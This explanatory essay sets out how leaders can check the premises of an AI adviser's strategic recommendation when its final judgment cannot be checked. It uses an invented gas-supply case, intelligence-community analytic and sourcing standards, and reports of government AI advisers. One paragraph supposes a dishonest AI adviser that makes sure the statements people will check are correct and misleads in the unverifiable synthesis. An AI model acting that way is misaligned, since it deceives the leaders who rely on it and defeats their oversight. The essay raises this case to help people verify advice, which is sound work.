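# Checking the premises of AI strategic advice when the conclusion cannot be checked

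## What can and cannot be checked in an AI's strategic advice

Strategic advice concerns the large choices on which many smaller ones depend, such as whether to join an alliance, build a pipeline or enter a market. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025), a theoretical paper, follows van den Steen in defining strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". Strategic choices tend to be hard to reverse, and people with the same information often disagree about them. Leaders have long taken advice on them from ministers, generals and intelligence services, and some now take it from AI as well.

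A leader who gets strategic advice from an AI can look up its figures, trace its sources and redo its sums, but she cannot check the final judgment in the same way. She therefore has to decide how much to trust that judgment once she has checked everything it is based on.

The *recommendation* is the course of action the AI adviser proposes, together with its case for it. A *premise* is any statement the recommendation depends on, whether a fact, a source's report, an estimate or an assumption. Some premises are *intermediate estimates*, which are numbers or probabilities the adviser works out on the way to its judgment. The *synthesis* is the step in which the adviser combines all the premises into a final judgment, and the reader cannot check this step. *Partial verification* means checking the premises but not the synthesis.

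The division between premises and synthesis is older than AI. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service. Officers collect information that a policymaker cannot gather herself, then process it in ways she cannot. Premises come mostly from collection and synthesis from processing, though even a price estimate involves some sense-making. A leader who asks an AI for a recommendation may be delegating much of both jobs.

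### Governments and AI advice in late 2026

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much of the work the AI did. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported only that AI generated the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) claimed in its title that no humans wrote it, but added that it "may be" the first of its kind. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report fully autonomous. None of the three gives the report's subject or any measure of its accuracy, so the episode is evidence that the CIA is willing to try AI-generated reports, but little evidence of their quality.

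Ellis said the agency will have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reported, and he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Defense One quotes him as saying that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards (the agency's rules for sound analysis). The Decoder reports that he stressed humans will go on making the important decisions. But key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, so a tool that drafts them comes close to doing the synthesis, and an analyst who tidies a fluent draft may not do the same thinking as one who starts from a blank page. The agency does not plan to wait until this is settled. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reported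 that summer that its director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We have to move fast."

The United Arab Emirates has come closer to AI advice in the full sense. On 2 September 2026 its Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and make recommendations, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026). Its advice will clearly be a synthesis, because the system will weigh proposals against national priorities, link new topics to past Cabinet decisions and present a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the Cabinet also approved a system for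 issuing decisions "within a governed framework" with AI support. That description leaves open how much of each decision a minister makes.

Nine days later, members of a national training programme for experts, rather than ministers, offered assurances on that point. They said in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) that the system would support leaders without replacing human judgement or accountability. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, called for governance rules covering transparency and validation.

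Ukraine is at an earlier stage. Its digital ministry has begun testing AI that reads government decisions and fills in a table showing who gains (the state, an industrial group, a particular business) and whether the effect on citizens and firms is positive, neutral or negative. 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок* reported in April 2026 that the ministry wants every bill and Cabinet decision to come with an AI brief for the prime minister and the speaker of parliament. The ministry also thinks it is technically possible to ask a model for a state budget that delivers 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. It says the results are not yet fully reliable and leaves the final decision to a person.

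A dispute in South Korea shows the line between premise and judgment more clearly than the other cases, although it did not quite involve strategic advice. On 21 October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung posted answers from Google's chatbot Gemini to defend his decision to have the heads of two agencies, one for investigation and one for prosecution, attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and got warnings that attendance could compromise the agencies' independence. Lee's public relations secretary replied that the president had used Gemini to check facts about laws, not to ask how to govern, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026).

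The defence works for part of what Lee posted. Gemini's answer cited the Government Organization Act, which places both agencies under the president's authority, and anyone can check that in the Act. Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* reports that the answer also dismissed the objections to attendance as sophistry. No statute settles that, because both camps could accept the same law and still disagree about who should attend. The newspaper attributed the conflicting answers to the premises and direction of the questions, and noted that the presidential office restricts generative AI in its internal work.

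In all four countries, someone in or near government has set a limit that keeps people in charge, but people can keep the right to decide without being able to check the advice. In *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter on AI and national strategy, Mazarr (2026) doubts that leaders will ever fully hand over strategic choices. Yet he points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain thinking let a model judge for them. A minister could do this while still signing every decision herself.

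### An invented example

This case and its figures are invented. A state imports much of its gas from one supplier, through a pipeline that crosses another country. An AI adviser estimates a 55% chance of a supply cut within three years, and therefore recommends that the government spend 2 billion on gas storage. The storage would avoid 6 billion of losses if a cut comes, but the 2 billion would be lost if none does.

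Call the chance of a cut *p*. Storage saves 6 billion with probability *p* and costs 2 billion for certain, so on average buying pays when

6*p* > 2, that is, when *p* > 1/3.

At a 55% chance, the average saving is 3.3 billion, or 1.3 billion after the cost. At 30%, it is 1.8 billion, so the purchase loses 0.2 billion on average. This calculation is deliberately crude because it ignores any resale value in the gas and treats every loss of the same size as equally bad. A government that especially feared an unheated winter might reasonably buy at a chance somewhat below one third.

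The invented adviser gives five premises for its 55% and its figure for losses, and each happens to belong to a different kind.

| Premise (invented) | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The country's present gas stocks stand at a stated level | Fact checkable now | Meter readings and operators' records |
| The supplier has reopened the transit contract | Source report | The source itself, other sources, the contract papers |
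| Replacement gas would cost a stated price during a cut | Estimate that a reader can recalculate | The same inputs and a second calculation |
| Parliament will vote a certain way on the contract | Forecast that resolves later | The vote, some months away |
| The supplier would give up revenue to gain political leverage | Assumption | Nothing within the reader's reach |

These kinds differ in what a successful check tells the leader. The stock figure can be checked directly against the stock itself. A staff member who finds the cable about the contract in the file has confirmed that the source reported it, but not that the report is true. Recalculating the price can catch a slip in the arithmetic, but it will repeat any error in the inputs. The prediction about the vote is an *interim forecast*, an estimate about an event that will be settled before the final outcome is known. The leader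 can test it while there may still be time to change course.

The kind of premise also depends on who is reading. The stock level is a fact for an engineer at the storage site, but a source report for a prime minister who has only the energy ministry's word for it. It stays a source report for her until she sends someone to check.

The importer has no way to check the assumption about the supplier's motives in time, though there may well be a truth about them. No record or event could show a value judgment to be true, such as how much a government should pay to spare its people a small chance of a terrible winter. A leader can still decide whether she shares the judgment, but she should be wary of agreeing too easily. *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026), an opinion article, warns that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective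 analysis". If the invented prime minister already thought the supplier a bully and her question to the AI showed it, the assumption about motives will look sound to her because it repeats her own view.

### Why the synthesis resists checking

The 55% is not in the table. The invented adviser reaches it by weighing the premises together, and everything after it is simple arithmetic that a reader can redo. The step that cannot be checked is therefore the one from the premises to the 55%. Suppose two competent analysts accept all five premises, but one puts the chance of a cut at 55% and the other at 30%. The first buys the storage and the second doesn't, and no fact in the file shows which of them is wrong. Economists call this "differing priors". Gans explains that rational people may hold different beliefs even with identical information, because they bring different mental models or expertise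 to it.

The invented government can't wait to see whether the advice is right before deciding, because that could take up to three years and the storage is useful only if it exists before the cut. It can use the outcome only to judge the advice afterwards.

It is also a poor test of the advice, because either outcome is quite possible whether the true chance of a cut is 30% or 55%. Suppose the prime minister begins by thinking the two analysts equally likely to be right. If the cut comes within three years, she should move to about 65 to 35 in favour of the one who said 55%. If it doesn't, she should move to about 61 to 39 in favour of the other. Either way, she learns only a little about which analyst was right. A weather forecaster has hundreds of days on which to show that rain follows a 55% forecast about 55% of the time, but the importer faces this supplier in these circumstances only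 once. Gans quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 of situations "far too unique" for statistics to guide anyone. Other states' gas disputes do still give a rough idea of what is normal, but somebody has to decide which of them resemble this one, and that judgment is open to the same kind of dispute as the one being tested.

The government also cannot see what would have happened under the option it did not take, so it lacks the evidence that would settle whether it chose well. If it buys and the supplier cuts, it sees a tolerable winter and has to estimate the 6 billion it would otherwise have lost. If it buys and no cut comes, critics will say that it wasted 2 billion. They may be right, but a supplier has less to gain from cutting off a customer with full storage, so the purchase may be the reason that no cut came. If the government declines to buy and the gas keeps flowing,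 the refusal will look wise, although even if the 55% estimate for a cut was correct, there was a 45% chance that the gas would keep flowing.

Readers can check an adviser's reasoning without waiting for results only if they can follow it. Gans opens with a *Star Trek* story in which the android officer Data takes command of a ship and makes decisions that put lives at risk without fully explaining them. A subordinate challenges him, and understands the strategy only after seeing how it turns out. Anyone whose adviser reasons better than they do is in the same position. Their objection or agreement shows little about whether the advice is sound, because they may have missed something the adviser saw or been persuaded by an argument they could not assess.

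Whether AI advisers are better at this step is a separate question. Gans presumes that AI is stronger where data are plentiful and people are stronger in novel or ambiguous situations, which would favour the human on most questions of strategy. He also cites earlier work by Shrestha and colleagues that leaves people to combine insights into a strategy. But he assumes this division of strengths in his April 2025 model and did not measure it, and the invented prime minister can't tell from the recommendation alone whether it holds in her case.

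The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the rival hypotheses considered and the source biases weighed, are normally left out of the finished document. AI tools could record each step in a log that others can search and audit, and each recorded step would give readers another premise to examine. But Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that even when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe that its answer came from that source. The same doubt seems to apply to a log of reasoning, which may not describe what produced the answer. Bryson still thinks people should check whether the sources agree with the answer, and set aside resources for doing so.

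In the invented case, such a log might show that the adviser considered a more ordinary explanation, that the supplier reopened the contract only to get a better price, and rejected it because of how the supplier behaved in an earlier dispute. The prime minister's staff can check what happened in that dispute, but not how far it should have moved the estimated chance of a cut towards 55%.

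## How far true premises support a conclusion

A successful check of a premise can raise a leader's trust in a recommendation in two ways. It makes her surer that the premise is true, so she can rely more on whatever follows from it. It is also some evidence that the adviser is competent and honest, in which case its synthesis may be good too. These two inferences need different assumptions, and a leader who confuses them can easily overestimate how much the check supports the recommendation.

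### The direct route and its ceiling

Let C be the supply cut that the invented adviser warns of, and let E be one of its premises, the report that the supplier has reopened the transit contract. Then

P(C) = P(C|E) P(E) + P(C|not E) P(not E).

Here P(C|E) is the chance of a cut if the report is true, and P(C|not E) is the chance if it is false. P(C) is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the report is to be true. Checking the report changes only the weights. Even a check that brings P(E) to 1 can raise P(C) only to P(C|E).

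The adviser's 55% takes the contract report as true. Suppose that if the report is false, the chance of a cut is only 20%, the *base rate*, meaning the share of comparable disputes that end in a cut. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the case.) If the report is 80% likely to be true, the chance of a cut is

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.48.

So a careful adviser would have said 48% before anyone checked the report, and a successful check raises the prime minister's estimate from 48% to 55%.

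Becoming certain of this important premise would raise her confidence in the conclusion by only 7 points. That gain is the difference the premise makes (35 points) multiplied by the chance that it was false (20%), so it will be small whenever the premise was already probable or the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the check found the premise false, her confidence would fall 28 points, to 20%, which is low enough to reverse the decision to buy storage. She can't expect a check to make her more confident on average, because an 80% chance of gaining 7 points exactly offsets a 20% chance of losing 28.

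The ceiling, P(C|E), is also the one number here that she cannot check. It is the adviser's judgment of what a reopened contract means given everything else in the file. Suppose she gives that judgment only 70% weight and the base rate the other 30%. Her estimate is then 0.7 × 48% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 40%, before the check and 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20%, or 44.5%, after it. The same perfect check now raises her estimate by only about 5 points and leaves it more than 10 points below the adviser's 55%. More work on the contract report won't close that gap, because her remaining doubt is about the adviser's judgment.

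Her staff might find new evidence while they are checking. If the contract papers show that the supplier has also asked for the right to leave early, that could take her above 55%, though how far above is again a matter of judgment.

### Why deductive arguments are different

In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose the transit contract lapses on 1 March if the supplier has reopened it, and the supplier has reopened it. Then the contract lapses on 1 March. That conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its *uncertainty* (the chance that it is false) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If each of the two premises is 95% certain, the conclusion is at least 90% certain.

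Patrick Suppes established this bound in 1966, and the logician Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). The bound makes premise checking powerful because a reader who removes all doubt about the premises brings the sum of their uncertainties to zero, which makes the conclusion certain.

Strategic judgments have no such bound. Even if the prime minister were certain of all five of the invented adviser's premises, the chance of no cut would still be 45% by the adviser's own figures, and it could be far higher if the adviser's judgment is poor.

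Adding a sixth premise, "If the other five are true, there will be a cut," turns the adviser's case into a deductive argument. The bound then applies, but it does not help. When the other five premises are certain, the sixth still has an uncertainty of 45%, and so does the conclusion. The prime minister cannot check the sixth premise, which now contains the synthesis.

### Several uncertain premises at once

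So far the adviser's other four premises have counted as true. Suppose instead that each is 90% likely to be true, while the contract report stays at 80%. The chance that all five are true is much lower, and how much lower depends on whether they tend to be false together. The table shows three possibilities, on the harsh assumption that if any one premise is false, the chance of a cut falls back to 20%.

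| How the errors fall (invented) | Chance that all five premises are true | Chance of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| No two premises are ever false together | 40% | 34% |
| Each premise is true or false independently of the others | 52% | 38% |
| The other four are false only when the contract report is false | 80% | 48% |

Storage is worth buying when the chance of a cut is above one third. In the top row, the case for buying it is barely strong enough, even though every premise is at least 80% likely.

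Premises from one source tend to be wrong together. If the energy ministry supplied both the stock figure and the contract report, it could have got both wrong through carelessness. The chance that all the premises are true is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. She should trust the other premises more if one passes a check and less if it fails, and treat agreement between them as only weak evidence for either.

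Readers seldom know how the errors are related, and not knowing this matters more as the list of premises gets longer. The chance that the contract report and one other premise are both true must lie between 70% and 80%, but the chance that all five premises are true can lie anywhere from 40% to 80%. *Degradation in Probability Logic* analyses a similar effect in several standard forms of inference, where adding premises widens the conclusion's possible range of probabilities.

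Even a deductive argument can fail to support its conclusion if it has many slightly uncertain premises. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that if an argument needs all twenty of its premises and each has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion could have a probability of zero.

Adams and Levine's remedy is redundancy, which means reasoning so that the conclusion does not depend on every premise. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, because a single wrong answer could make that false. Concluding that at least 600 are is much safer, because that fails only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainty of "at least 600" could not exceed about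 21%, however the errors were related. If the errors were independent, it would be almost zero, but Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, so the lower figure does not follow from logic alone.

A strategic recommendation can also rest on redundant evidence. If three separate lines of evidence each support a cut, the recommendation may still hold when one of them turns out to be wrong, and the table above would be too pessimistic. The reader has to find out whether the adviser's premises support the conclusion separately or only together, because a list of premises doesn't show which.

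Some true premises give a conclusion no support. Evidence supports a conclusion only if it is more likely to appear when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Someone who moves from the 20% base rate to 55% has treated the evidence as about five times as likely to appear before a cut as otherwise. But a supplier that only wanted a better price might reopen the contract just as readily as one planning a cut. If so, the right multiple is one, and the reader should stay at 20% even if the report is true. P(C|E) and P(C|not E) are then equal, so nothing her staff discover about the report can change P(C).

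### How people handle a doubtful first step

The invented adviser gave its 55% estimate by treating a report as certain when it was only 80% likely to be true. Psychologists studied this kind of mistake in the 1970s in work on multistage inference, in which a person must first judge whether a report is true and then judge what it would mean. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, named a suspected shortcut in which people settle on the most likely answer at the first stage and neglect the others at the next.

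Earlier experiments had found similar overconfidence. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts, who showed people information too briefly for them to be sure what they had seen. People drew conclusions that were too strong, and the excess grew with how important the information they thought they had seen seemed. They apparently did not realize that the same loss of reliability should weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence.

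The results of Johnson's own experiment, for the US Army, were more complicated. He gave problems about two urns to 22 soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. In one version, the first urn held 90 red balls and 10 blue, and the second held 10 red and 90 blue. An agent reported the colours of balls drawn from one of the urns, and the soldiers knew how often that agent told the truth. They had to say which urn the balls had more likely come from and give odds.

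The soldiers in Johnson's study were almost perfect at naming the urn, with one error in 1,320 problems, but they were much worse at estimating the odds. Suppose an agent who is right 60% of the time reports a single red ball. If the report were certain, the odds in favour of the mostly red urn would be 9 to 1. The correct calculation, which Johnson took partly from Schum and DuCharme, allows for false reports as well as true ones. The agent would report red 58% of the time if the ball came from the mostly red urn (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 42% of the time if it came from the other, so the correct odds are only about 1.4 to 1. Of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 described working out the odds from the sample and multiplying them by the agent's reliability, which here gives 0.6 × 9, or 5.4 to 1.

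These soldiers discounted doubtful reports, but they used a rule that discounts bad sources far too little. They were generally too cautious with reliable agents, and their odds were mostly too high with the 60% agent. The experiment was small, and its problems were much easier than a gas dispute because the soldiers were told how reliable each source was, which a minister usually has to guess. Still, anyone reading a recommendation could make the same mistake as the soldiers, who were nearly always right about which conclusion the evidence favored but could badly misjudge how strongly it did so.

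### Calculating confidence in safety arguments

A formula might work better than intuition, and safety engineers, who face a similar problem, have tried to find one. Operators of some systems, such as railways and offshore platforms, must write a safety case, which combines test results and other evidence with an argument that the system is safe. An assessor must then decide whether to accept the whole argument. Researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in its conclusion from confidence in its parts. With a reliable method of this kind, a leader who had checked the premises of a recommendation could calculate how far to trust it.

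Graydon and Holloway's NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), examined twelve such techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then altered it to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found at least one implausible answer for nine of the techniques. Of the other three papers, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuited to the test.

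Some methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one altered example, engineers had to deal with 21 hazards, and the method scored the evidence for overall safety at 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence on a single hazard strongly unfavourable, which cut that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to about 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable, even though one uncontrolled hazard may be enough to cause a disaster. When they then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the overall score fell to 0.08.

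Another method gave almost the same result even when a step on which everything else depended was very doubtful. With 85% confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards, the method gave 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, meaning that the engineers had almost certainly missed something, confidence in safety fell only to 86%.

These cases show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they do. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might go wrong in extreme cases and still be accurate in most, but they found no strong evidence that any of these methods was. The best support included an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate.

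A leader's staff could make the same mistake with much simpler arithmetic. If they confirm 20 of a recommendation's 21 premises, they can truthfully report that 95% of the premises passed, but that percentage doesn't help if the contract report is the false one.

### What the indirect route must assume

The estimate of 44.5% after a successful check was calculated with the prime minister's weight on the adviser's judgment unchanged at 70%. On the indirect route, a successful check can also raise that weight, but only if an adviser with good judgment is more likely to pass than one with poor judgment.

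The size of the effect depends on how much more likely an adviser with good judgment is to be right about the contract. Suppose she thinks that a contract report would be true 86% of the time from an adviser with good judgment and 66% of the time from one with poor judgment. (Given her 70% weight on good judgment, these average out to the 80% she started with.) If the check confirms the report, that weight rises from 70% to about 75%, and her estimate of a cut rises from 44.5% to about 46%. If the figures were 95% and 45%, the weight would rise to about 83% and the estimate to about 49%. If both kinds of adviser were right 80% of the time, the check would give her no information about the adviser's judgment.

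It is easy to design a check that competent and incompetent advisers both pass. One method that Graydon and Holloway examined judges a list of hazards partly by whether someone independent verified it, whether there are records of who attended the workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. They imagined two engineers with a long history of incompetence, one writing the list and the other verifying it. The answer on each point can still be a confident yes, because a record of incompetence is also information on competence, and the method can then rate the list as highly trustworthy. Checking that an AI's citations exist could be just as undemanding, because an AI can cite real documents and still misjudge what they mean.

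The prime minister must also assume that an adviser who gets the premises right is good at combining them into a conclusion. This is often a fair guess about human experts, since an analyst who is careless with facts may be careless with everything else. It is a weaker guess about an AI if Gans is right to presume that people do better than AI in novel situations. The AI's success in finding a contract and reading it correctly would then be poor evidence that it can judge what a supplier will do in an unprecedented dispute.

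An adviser may also know which of its statements people will check. A dishonest adviser would make sure those were right and mislead in how it combines them, where nobody can catch it. It might pass more checks than an honest adviser that makes ordinary mistakes. The prime minister can learn more by checking statements the adviser did not expect her to check, but a good result still shows only that it was honest about those statements.

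A failed check is usually stronger evidence about the adviser than a successful one. With the 86% and 66% figures, success raises the weight she gives the adviser's judgment by about 5 points, while failure lowers it by about 21, to 49%. This drop matters for everything else the adviser has told her, but hardly for her estimate of a cut, which falls to the base rate anyway once the contract report turns out to be false.

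## Setting out a recommendation so that it can be checked

An AI usually gives its recommendation in prose, where a meter reading, a second-hand report and a guess can appear in the same sentence and sound equally certain. Before the prime minister's staff can check the premises, they need a list that gives the source, kind and role of each premise (its role is what the recommendation uses it for). The AI can draft this list, but the staff have to know what a good one looks like.

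US intelligence agencies have had written rules on this since 2007. Congress called for them in a 2004 reform act, which drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024). The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. Later amendments to ICD 203 deal with staff training and the ombuds who hears complaints about biased analysis, not with how analysts should write.

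ICD 203 bars analysts from shaping an assessment to suit a policy. They would estimate the chance of a supply cut and leave the decision about storage to someone else. The hypothetical adviser estimates the chance and also recommends what to do about storage, so a list of its premises has to include costs and benefits. The directive offers less guidance on those.

### Separating information from assumptions and judgments

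ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how an error in the assumption would affect the judgment.

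Suppose the adviser writes, "The supplier has reopened the transit contract to gain political leverage." This sentence combines a report (the supplier reopened the contract) with an assumption (it did so for leverage). A staff member who finds the contract papers could easily mark the whole sentence as confirmed, although the papers contain nothing about motive.

Another of the directive's standards covers logical argument. Analysts should put the main message first, support each judgment with relevant information and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge important information that points the other way. A reader can use this standard to catch contradictions, such as an adviser arguing on one page that the supplier is desperate for cash and on another that it would happily give up revenue. But the standard doesn't specify how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate, so the two analysts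 who put the chance of a cut at 30% and 55% could both meet it.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Likelihood* is how probable the adviser says an event is, and *confidence* is how well supported it says that judgment is. ICD 203 treats them separately and provides two fixed sets of terms for likelihood.

| Chance | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
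| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands help when a reader would otherwise have to guess what "likely" means, but they can be too wide for a decision, so the prime minister should ask for the probability as a number. The one-third threshold for buying the storage falls inside the "unlikely" band. At 21% the purchase loses about 0.7 billion on average, and at 44% it gains about 0.6 billion, yet an analyst would call both chances "unlikely". The adviser's 55% is on a boundary, so "roughly even chance" and "likely" both fit it.

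Analysts who use a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that a cut is likely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader may take "moderate" to describe the chance of a cut. The invented adviser could instead write, "The chance of a cut within three years is 55%. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it depends heavily on one report that we could not confirm."

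The rule separates the two ideas on the page but doesn't settle what confidence means. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law, describes years of confusion over that meaning. ICD 203 did not define confidence levels. Most agencies used high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

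The paper also argues that the two scales cannot be fully independent. In its example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that she has low confidence in this. Her statement makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. A 55% estimate, however, could come from excellent evidence on an evenly balanced question or from almost no evidence at all.

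The prime minister therefore learns little from a confidence label unless the adviser explains it. She could ask how far the estimate would move if a particular premise failed. In the invented case, it falls from 55% to 20% if the contract report is false. Knowing that is more useful to her than the word "low", and her staff can look into the report.

### Recording where each premise came from

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), sets the rules for sources. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates it to January 2015. The directive gives analysts several tools that would also suit an AI's recommendation.

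A *source reference citation* is a numbered endnote with enough detail for a reader to find the source. Analysts must add one whenever they name a source in the text or rely on one in their analysis, and it should point to the most original source they can use. A *source descriptor* briefly explains what makes that source more or less believable, such as its age, its access to the facts, its motives or the possibility that someone is using it to deceive. A *source summary statement* does the same for all the sources together, and should cover which matter most to the main judgments and where they corroborate or contradict each other.

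The invented adviser might cite the contract report as "Energy ministry cable, 3 May, page 2". In the descriptor, the adviser might add that the ministry heard the report from one official in the transit country, who had not seen the contract and whose government would profit from new terms. In the summary, the adviser might point out that the stock figure also came through the ministry, and that no independent evidence confirms the contract report. A reader with only the citation could confirm that the cable exists but would not learn any of these details.

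ICD 206 also requires analysts to list background reading separately, and they may not add to that list just to show how much they looked at. The same rule would be useful for AI reports, because a long list of links can look like strong support even if the argument uses only two of them. Analysts must also keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages. They normally keep it for at least a year, but if a product's judgments cover a set period, such as the next three years, they keep it for that period, up to five years.

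In December 2024, ODNI issued another standard, ICS 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced an unpublished version from 2017 and covers AI-generated reporting, including output from generative AI. An unofficial guide by Pangea Research explains that analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed, because a different model version or prompt can change the output. South Korean politicians, for example, got different answers from Gemini when they worded their questions differently. The guide adds that when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created the data and what changes the provider made.

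Naming the AI is not enough, though. If the staff write "AI adviser" in the source column beside the contract report, they record that the AI passed the report on but not the cable it came from. The AI is the right source only for what it worked out itself. Even the CIA has not settled how to make this distinction. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief relays Michael Ellis's remark that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, and it lists how to distinguish an AI's synthesis from human judgment as an open question.

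### Splitting the text into claims

Suppose the invented recommendation contains this sentence: "Unless parliament accepts the new terms, the supplier, which according to the ministry has reopened the contract, will probably cut deliveries, as it did in the earlier dispute." The staff can't mark the sentence true or false as a whole, because it makes several claims:

- The ministry reported that the supplier has reopened the contract.
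- The supplier has reopened the contract.
- The supplier cut deliveries in the earlier dispute.
- If parliament rejects the new terms, the supplier will probably cut deliveries.

A person or a program can easily change the meaning of a recommendation when splitting it into separate claims. Shortening the last claim to "The supplier will probably cut deliveries" drops the condition, so the staff will test a stronger claim than the adviser wrote. Dropping "according to the ministry" presents the ministry's claim as fact. "It did so in the earlier dispute" keeps the adviser's words, but a checker who sees only that line can't tell who did what, or when.

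The remedy is to restore each claim's names, dates and conditions so that a person who has never seen the recommendation could check it. But if the adviser did not say which earlier dispute it meant, whoever fills in the date is guessing, and a wrong guess creates a claim the adviser never made. Comparing each finished claim with the original sentence catches some of these mistakes, and asking the adviser may catch others.

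Linking words are harder to preserve. "As it did in the earlier dispute" implies that the supplier's past behaviour is a good guide to what it will do now, which none of the four claims includes. All four could be true and the inference still poor, perhaps because the supplier had a different government at the time. The staff should add the inference as a separate claim. They may not be able to look it up, but they can see that the argument depends on it and ask why the adviser believes it.

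Splitting the text also produces many claims that are trivial to confirm, such as that the ministry sent a cable. A high share of confirmed claims may therefore reflect how finely someone split the text.

### The gas recommendation as a premise table

The table below sets out the invented recommendation in this way. The first five rows give the adviser's stated premises in fuller wording. The staff found the next three by asking what else the argument needed.

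| Premise (invented) | Source | Kind | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas stocks were at the stated level on 1 May | Operators' records, through the energy ministry | Fact checkable now | Low stocks make a cut more damaging and so more useful to the supplier |
| The supplier has reopened the transit contract | Ministry cable of 3 May, from one official in the transit country | Source report | Raises the chance of a cut from 20% to 55% |
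| Replacement gas would cost the stated price during a cut | Adviser's calculation from market prices | Estimate that a reader can recalculate | Supports the 6 billion in avoided losses |
| Parliament will reject the supplier's new terms | Adviser's own forecast | Forecast that resolves later | Makes a long dispute more likely |
| The supplier would give up revenue for political leverage | None | Assumption | Rules out the reading that it only wants a better price |
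| About 20% of comparable disputes end in a cut | None given | Estimate, once the adviser lists the disputes | Starting point for the 55% |
| Builders can finish the storage before a cut comes | None given | Forecast that resolves later | Without it, storage saves nothing |
| The supplier's past behaviour is a good guide to this dispute | None | Assumption | Connects the earlier cut to this one |
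| Together, these premises make a cut 55% likely | Adviser's judgment | Synthesis | Produces the figure that justifies buying |

Under "Source", the table shows that the first two premises came through the ministry. It also shows how much of the case has no outside source. The premise about building time is important, but it was easy to miss in the prose because the adviser took for granted that the storage would be ready.

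The last row is there so that nobody mistakes a table full of confirmed premises for a confirmed recommendation.

### How reliably people and machines meet the standards

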